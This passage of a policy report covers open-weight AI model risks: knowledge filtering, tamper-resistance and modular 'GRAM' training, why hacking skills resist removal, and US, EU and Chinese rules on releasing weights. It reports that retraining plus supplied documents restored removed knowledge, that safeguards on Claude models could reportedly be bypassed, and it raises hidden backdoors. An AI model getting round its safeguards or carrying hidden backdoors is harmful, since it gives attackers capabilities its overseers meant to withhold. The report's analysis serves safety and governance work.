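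Methods that aim for stronger resistance to retraining can have greater drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues decided against testing one well-known method, TAR, partly because it takes a lot of computing. Earlier researchers had also found that it made models less fluent, damaged unrelated abilities, and didn't hold up well against retraining.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than separately against several kinds of attack. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. Özcan and colleagues think it's too early to dismiss such methods and want developers to invest more in them. That seems reasonable for research, but on these results a regulator shouldn't allow a dangerous model's release because of tamper-resistance training alone.

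### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A developer might want to publish a model without knowledge of advanced virology and also sell a complete version to vetted laboratories. Filtering would require training two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to produce both versions from one training run. The work comes from the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

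Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The output of a layer is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 16 possible versions of the model. For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the rest.

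Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of a normal training run that an ordinary model would need to predict a text equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as a fully trained ordinary model. In an experiment with children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for topics whose modules stayed on. One topic scored 0.61 with its module off, compared with 0.65 for a separate model trained without that topic. General knowledge of English helps a model predict any story, so the ratio doesn't fall to zero.

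They then trained models on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Turning off a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance hardly changed. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

GRAM did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. On the subjects meant to be removed, the model scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better, probably because GRAM's modules absorb related text even when it has no label. This could matter in practice because a developer can't correctly label every dangerous page on the internet.

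The tampering tests on GRAM are much less demanding than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attempt would restore some of the knowledge. Since turning off a module imitates filtering, it presumably also fails when the user supplies the missing information.

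On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size than smaller ones did. That is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues add that the larger models still do better on those subjects in absolute terms. A regulator would care about the absolute level, because a weapon doesn't become harder to make when the ordinary model improves.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The researchers measured only how well the models predict text. They don't yet know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

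A developer that published part of such a model would have to guard the rest. In a version with 800 million weights, each module had about 49 million, or roughly 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Anyone who stole a withheld module could add the missing knowledge back to the public model.

None of these methods affects weights that people have already downloaded. Filtering virology out of a new model adds no protection if an existing open model already contains as much of it as the new one would have without filtering. Filtering helps later, when new models would otherwise give much better biological advice than the old ones, but only if most publishers of leading models do it.

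### Why hacking skills are harder to remove

Dangerous biology is specialised knowledge that most users of language models never need. Hacking has much more in common with ordinary work. To attack a program, a model has to read code, find mistakes, try something, and work out why it failed, as programmers do when they repair software.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training text, but not for broader tendencies such as writing abusive language. Some hacking knowledge, such as the details of a particular attack technique, is precise enough to filter, and removing it might slow down an unskilled user. But an attacker can often give the model those details, just as the testers give it the flaw in ExploitBench.

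The cybersecurity module in GRAM is weak evidence that the rest can be separated. Roland and colleagues trained it on research papers and then measured how well the model predicted similar papers. A model could get worse at predicting papers without getting worse at hacking. They had more direct evidence for programming languages, but the language they chose was rare in the rest of the training text, and attackers mostly need common ones.

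The gpt-oss study shows how much hacking depends on general ability. Even after special training, the model couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands, struggling with tools and stopping too soon. Developers are trying hard to fix these problems because paying customers run into them too. As they succeed, their models will probably get better at hacking, even if the developers remove every article about hacking from the training text.

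Developers have some choice about the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 might have been less dangerous if Z.AI had not trained it on cyber tasks. But training in programming probably improves hacking ability too, and others could have added the cyber training once the weights were public.

Removing hacking skills from models would also hurt defenders such as Mozilla and Hugging Face, which needed models with those skills. A requirement to filter training text therefore makes more sense for biology than for hacking, where a few more weeks to fix software before a release would probably do more good.

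## What governments restrict now, and whether a limit could be enforced

Governments would probably have to impose either measure, filtering training text or delaying releases, because a developer that adopts one voluntarily gives its rivals an advantage. By December 2026 no major government had a general rule against publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The European Union makes publishers of the largest models test them, and two American states require disclosure. The US government has concentrated on Chinese companies, and China has drafted export rules that could cover weights before a developer publishes them.

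### Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It partly exempts developers that publish a model's weights and describe its design under a free licence. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission doesn't count a licence as free if large commercial users have to negotiate separately, so Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption under Moonshot's terms.

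A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Whatever the licence, the developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though this last duty has little effect once the weights are public.

The computing limit catches some models and misses others that are just as good. A common estimate of the computing used in training is

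operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit. DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed it, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. The Commission can designate a model below the limit if it is capable enough, but someone has to test the model first.

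The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but Özcan and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that existing rules weren't equipped for models that nobody can recall.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law exempts open-weight models or forbids anyone to publish them. Regulators will probably learn little about open models from incident reports, because publishers rarely see what people do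 with the models.

California nearly adopted a stricter law. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing very expensive models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut those models down. Legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, which answered one objection from open-source developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them.

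Two months earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, had recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The tests of GLM-5.3 are the sort of evidence it meant, but the federal government has not used them to limit American releases.

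### The order that shut down Claude Fable 5

The US government's most drastic action against any AI model targeted two closed ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities.

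On 26 June the department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic announced on 30 June, 18 days after the order, that it could restore Fable 5 too. The company said it would give federal authorities early access to its new models for testing, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. The department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Harvard Law Review's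 *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the underlying question unsettled.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to both models. A similar order could not have had the same effect on a model whose weights were already published, and US export rules have mostly not covered such models. In January 2025 the department required a licence to export closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the rule did not cover open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its closed weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Trump administration has chosen not to enforce the rule.

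### Washington and Chinese models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered milder measures, including a security warning, supply-chain rules, and restrictions on trade with Chinese developers through the Commerce Department's Entity List. They also considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these measures.

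Kimi K3 revived the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies that distilled American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings seemed certain. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, the administration discussed options that included a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. It backed off after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive.

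Z.AI's experience suggests that Americans could still use a developer's models after it was put on the Entity List, although Axios writes that a listing would effectively cut off access. Z.AI is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, yet Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware in July. The list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, such as chips and software, and someone who downloads a published file sends the company nothing. A listing might still deter cautious corporate lawyers. Treasury sanctions would go further, because they could stop American hosts from paying Moonshot the share of revenue it wants.

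The two House committees that investigated Chinese models made 12 recommendations in November. According to Smalley, the committees want to bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. None of these would stop a company like Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests' questions. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says the committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

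Several proposals in Congress take a similar approach, and none would limit what an American developer may publish. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department in July to keep Chinese models away from agencies and contractors, warning that audits give only limited assurance against hidden backdoors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. The No Adversarial AI Act, described by MeriTalk, would stop federal agencies from using such models without special approval. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

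### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited group would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. A Chinese researcher quoted there says "core" large models would be prohibited and "important" ones restricted, which normally means the exporter needs a licence. Global Times is a state newspaper, so its report is a good guide to how Beijing wants people to read the draft, but not to how strictly officials will apply it.

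The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. It excludes access through programming interfaces, websites and apps, and technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the Commerce Ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

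GLM-5.3 is already public, so the draft wouldn't affect it, but Z.AI might need a licence before publishing the weights of a successor. If officials refused licences only for the most dangerous models, China would have something close to the capability threshold that Western advocates of restriction want, whereas refusing them for the most valuable models would protect Chinese industry and affect safety only by accident. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a model's ranking matters, which would fit either policy, since the best models tend to be both valuable and dangerous.

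The ministry closed its consultation on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the draft came out, and must continue until final rules replace it. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the draft did not immediately stop open releases. Raschka found no better open model in the following month, but a month is too short to show that the draft discouraged releases.

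CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. In August, Webster (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government was still undecided. Xi Jinping called for openness and for "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it must have judged the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change that judgment, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it.

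China's draft would not restrict online services but might require a licence for unpublished weights, whereas the American order against Anthropic restricted an online service. The older American rule exempted open weights. The Chinese approach makes more sense for preventing misuse, because a provider can still cut off a customer of an online service.

### Who a rule would bind

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could act at six points between the chip factory and the user.

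| Point of control | Whom the rule binds | What it can stop | How people evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Chipmakers, exporters, owners of data centres | Training of new models abroad | Smuggling, remote rental, Chinese-made chips |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | First publication | Moving abroad, leaks, staying just below a threshold |
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face, GitHub and similar companies | Casual downloads | Foreign sites, file sharing, altered copies |
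| Cloud providers | Companies that run models or rent out servers | Large-scale use by people without hardware | Foreign providers, private use of a rented server |
| Business users | Companies that a regulator can audit | Use in products and contracts | Renamed models, suppliers that don't disclose what they use |
| Individuals with a copy | Anyone who has the file | Very little | Keeping quiet |

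### Chips and developers

Chip controls act at an early stage and apply to few companies. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it aims to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

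Nine days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not launch until 2027, and that Moonshot's release gap could grow from six months to twelve or more. If every leading open developer fell behind by another six months, a four-month lag would grow to ten months. But these are forecasts, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier controls.

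China also has a growing domestic supply of AI chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that the country's several hundred older chipmaking machines can almost certainly produce millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which Huawei will turn into AI chips. AEI wants tighter controls on such machines, so it has reason to stress the danger, but controls on Nvidia's chips will do less as China makes more of its own. The United States has also weakened its controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says will help China develop better models.

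Chip controls also hold back a model that summarises medical notes as much as one that writes browser exploits, and they don't restrict access to published weights. They may even encourage publication, because a company without enough chips to serve its customers has more reason to let others run its model.

A rule on developers is much more precise, since it can target only models that fail a test. It also applies before release, the last point at which one organisation controls the weights. But each government can bind only developers within its jurisdiction. American law couldn't have stopped Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3, and Chinese law doesn't cover Amazon's Ergo.

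The US government might also struggle to restrict American developers. In *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody writes or reads a model's billions of weights, so a court could treat weights differently. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This would probably mean narrow criteria, quick decisions and a right to appeal.

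Some controls would end open release altogether. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, so they could no longer let anyone download the file. A rule that allowed open release of models judged safe enough would avoid this problem for those models.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

A hosting site can block a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. But the fingerprint changes if someone compresses or fine-tunes the model, and sites already hold huge numbers of altered copies. To block those too, the site would have to judge whether each one was made from the banned model. Users could also get the model from a site abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or share the file directly, as people did with LLaMA in 2023.

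A model's size does little to stop people from copying it after release. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 is about 377 GB, which takes under eight and a half hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. A takedown in the first minutes might work, but after the first day somebody will have a copy.

Cloud providers are a better target for regulation, because most people can't run the largest open models on their own machines. A company that hosts Kimi K3 and charges for access can screen requests, keep logs and ban accounts, as the provider of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act, and that governments should rely on them instead of export controls. Requiring hosts to take these measures would restore some of the safeguards that the developer gave up,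 without restricting the weights.

It would do much less about customers who rent a bare server and load the model themselves. A server with eight 80 GB chips has enough memory for the compressed GLM-5.3. The provider ordinarily sees how heavily the chips are being used, but not what the model is writing. Governments could require providers to check customers' identities, as banks do. The Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies in 2024 but never finished the rule. Criminals could use stolen identities or a provider in a country without such a rule, though this would take them more time and leave more traces.

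Making hosts liable for security breaches, as US officials considered in 2025, could backfire by leading customers to run Chinese models themselves, without supervision. A host can't guarantee that a model it didn't train has no hidden flaws, so if one breach could cost more than years of hosting fees, sensible hosts would drop Chinese models.

### Companies and private copies

Large companies are the easiest users to regulate. They sign contracts, undergo audits and have a lot to lose, so most would obey a ban even if officials rarely checked. But they may not know which models they are using. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that someone can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. For example, a programming tool might be built on a Chinese model, and its customers might use it to write software for a government contractor. A bill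 of materials would help honest suppliers tell their customers which models a product contains, but it wouldn't expose a supplier that lied.

Access to these companies can also give foreign developers a reason to cooperate. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes letting any model into the US market if it passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Moonshot would have a reason to submit its models because it wants a share of what American hosts earn. Market access would matter less to a developer that gives its weights away with almost no conditions and expects little American revenue. If a model failed the tests after its weights were public, criminals would still have it.

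A ban on private possession would be nearly impossible to enforce. Qwen3.6 27B fits in 15 GB, so a person can keep it on a memory stick and run it without an internet connection. Police could find it only by searching the person's devices. Prosecutors could add a possession charge against a hacker arrested for something else, but the ban would mainly deter hobbyists, researchers and small businesses. Just Security similarly says a hasty ban on Chinese models is "bound to fail".

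### From a ban in Washington to a criminal abroad

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker lived outside the United States, a US ban on American businesses using DeepSeek's models would not have applied to them, even if it had been in force since 1 July.

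American companies would have begun replacing the models, but the slowest replacements, such as the one DoorDash said could take six months, would have been unfinished when the attacks began. American cloud companies would have stopped selling access to DeepSeek's models. Hugging Face, as an American business, might have had to remove the files.

Little would have changed for the attacker, because the weights were already public and copies on foreign sites would have stayed up. An attacker who had been buying answers from an American host would have had to switch to a foreign one. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a foreign host charged 50% more, a thousand such attempts would have cost about $1,790 instead of $1,190, a difference too small to deter someone hoping to rob a bank.

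If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have closed the account, but a ban on American businesses using its models wouldn't have required it to. The ban also wouldn't have cut DeepSeek's income much, because companies that run its free weights on their own servers pay it nothing.

Defenders in the United States would have lost more. A security team that relied on a DeepSeek model to analyse break-ins would have had to replace it, perhaps during an attack. Uren opposes an outright ban partly for this reason. He describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in in hours instead of days. The ban could still have protected American companies from hidden flaws in the models, which is a reasonable aim but separate from stopping foreign criminals.

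Other measures might have hindered this attacker. China could have stopped DeepSeek from publishing the model, though the attacker might then have used another open model. The banks could have had better defences. If all hosts had monitored for attacks, the attacker would have had to run the model privately, which requires more money and skill. The American ban would have made a difference only if losing American users had persuaded DeepSeek to stop publishing before the weights came out.

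### What the United States and China would need to agree on

Together the two countries control nearly all the developers at the open frontier, so by agreement they could enforce a limit that neither could enforce alone. AsiaOne reports that they have already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. None of these steps limits what companies may publish.

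An agreement would need a shared definition of a dangerous model. A limit on computing power would be easy to write down but would become outdated sooner than tests of what a model can do. The governments could agree, for example, that a developer must not immediately publish a model that builds complete browser exploits above a certain rate or gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. They would have to test a version with its refusals removed, because a criminal would use that version. They might be able to share cyber tests fairly freely, but a detailed biological test could help someone make a weapon, so for biology they would probably exchange methods and results and keep the questions secret.

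They would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. For hacking, a fixed delay might be enough. If both countries had required 60 days between announcing such a model and publishing its weights, GLM-5.3 would have come out about 189 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, instead of 143. An organisation that needs 200 days to fix a flaw would then have been exposed for 11 days instead of 57. Defenders in both countries would need access to the model during the delay, or the time would be wasted. For biology, 60 days would achieve very little, and the governments would have to consider withholding the weights until defences improved or the developer had removed the dangerous knowledge.

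A limit on publication would be easier to verify than most arms control, because either government could download a suspicious published model and test it within days, without sending inspectors. Secret models are much harder to check, and this agreement wouldn't stop either country from building them for its army. Leaks are also harder to check, because a government could let a company's weights out and call it theft. The agreement would therefore need minimum security standards for dangerous weights and a duty to report losses quickly through the incident channel.

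China would need to gain something from the bargain. Open release has brought Chinese developers users, investment and goodwill abroad, while the leading American companies earn most of their money from closed models. China would therefore lose more from a rule that restricted only publication. Applying the same tests to closed models would make the rule fairer and cover real dangers, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. China may also ask for better access to chips, which the United States has just restricted further.

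A dispute over distillation could complicate the talks. In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is common in both countries. Washington could delay an agreement on dangerous releases for years if it insisted on settling this dispute first. Both governments have reason to fear a model that helps someone start a pandemic, regardless of who trained it or whose data they used.

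Other countries would eventually have to join any agreement between the United States and China to hold back some open models. Their own open models are well behind American and Chinese ones for now, but if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling about tenfold a year, developers in Europe, South Korea or the Gulf could reach today's dangerous abilities within a few years. The United States and China could offer these countries chips and early access to defensive models in return for following the same rules. Without such an offer, a company in a third country could attract worldwide attention by publishing the kind of model the United States and China had agreed to hold back.
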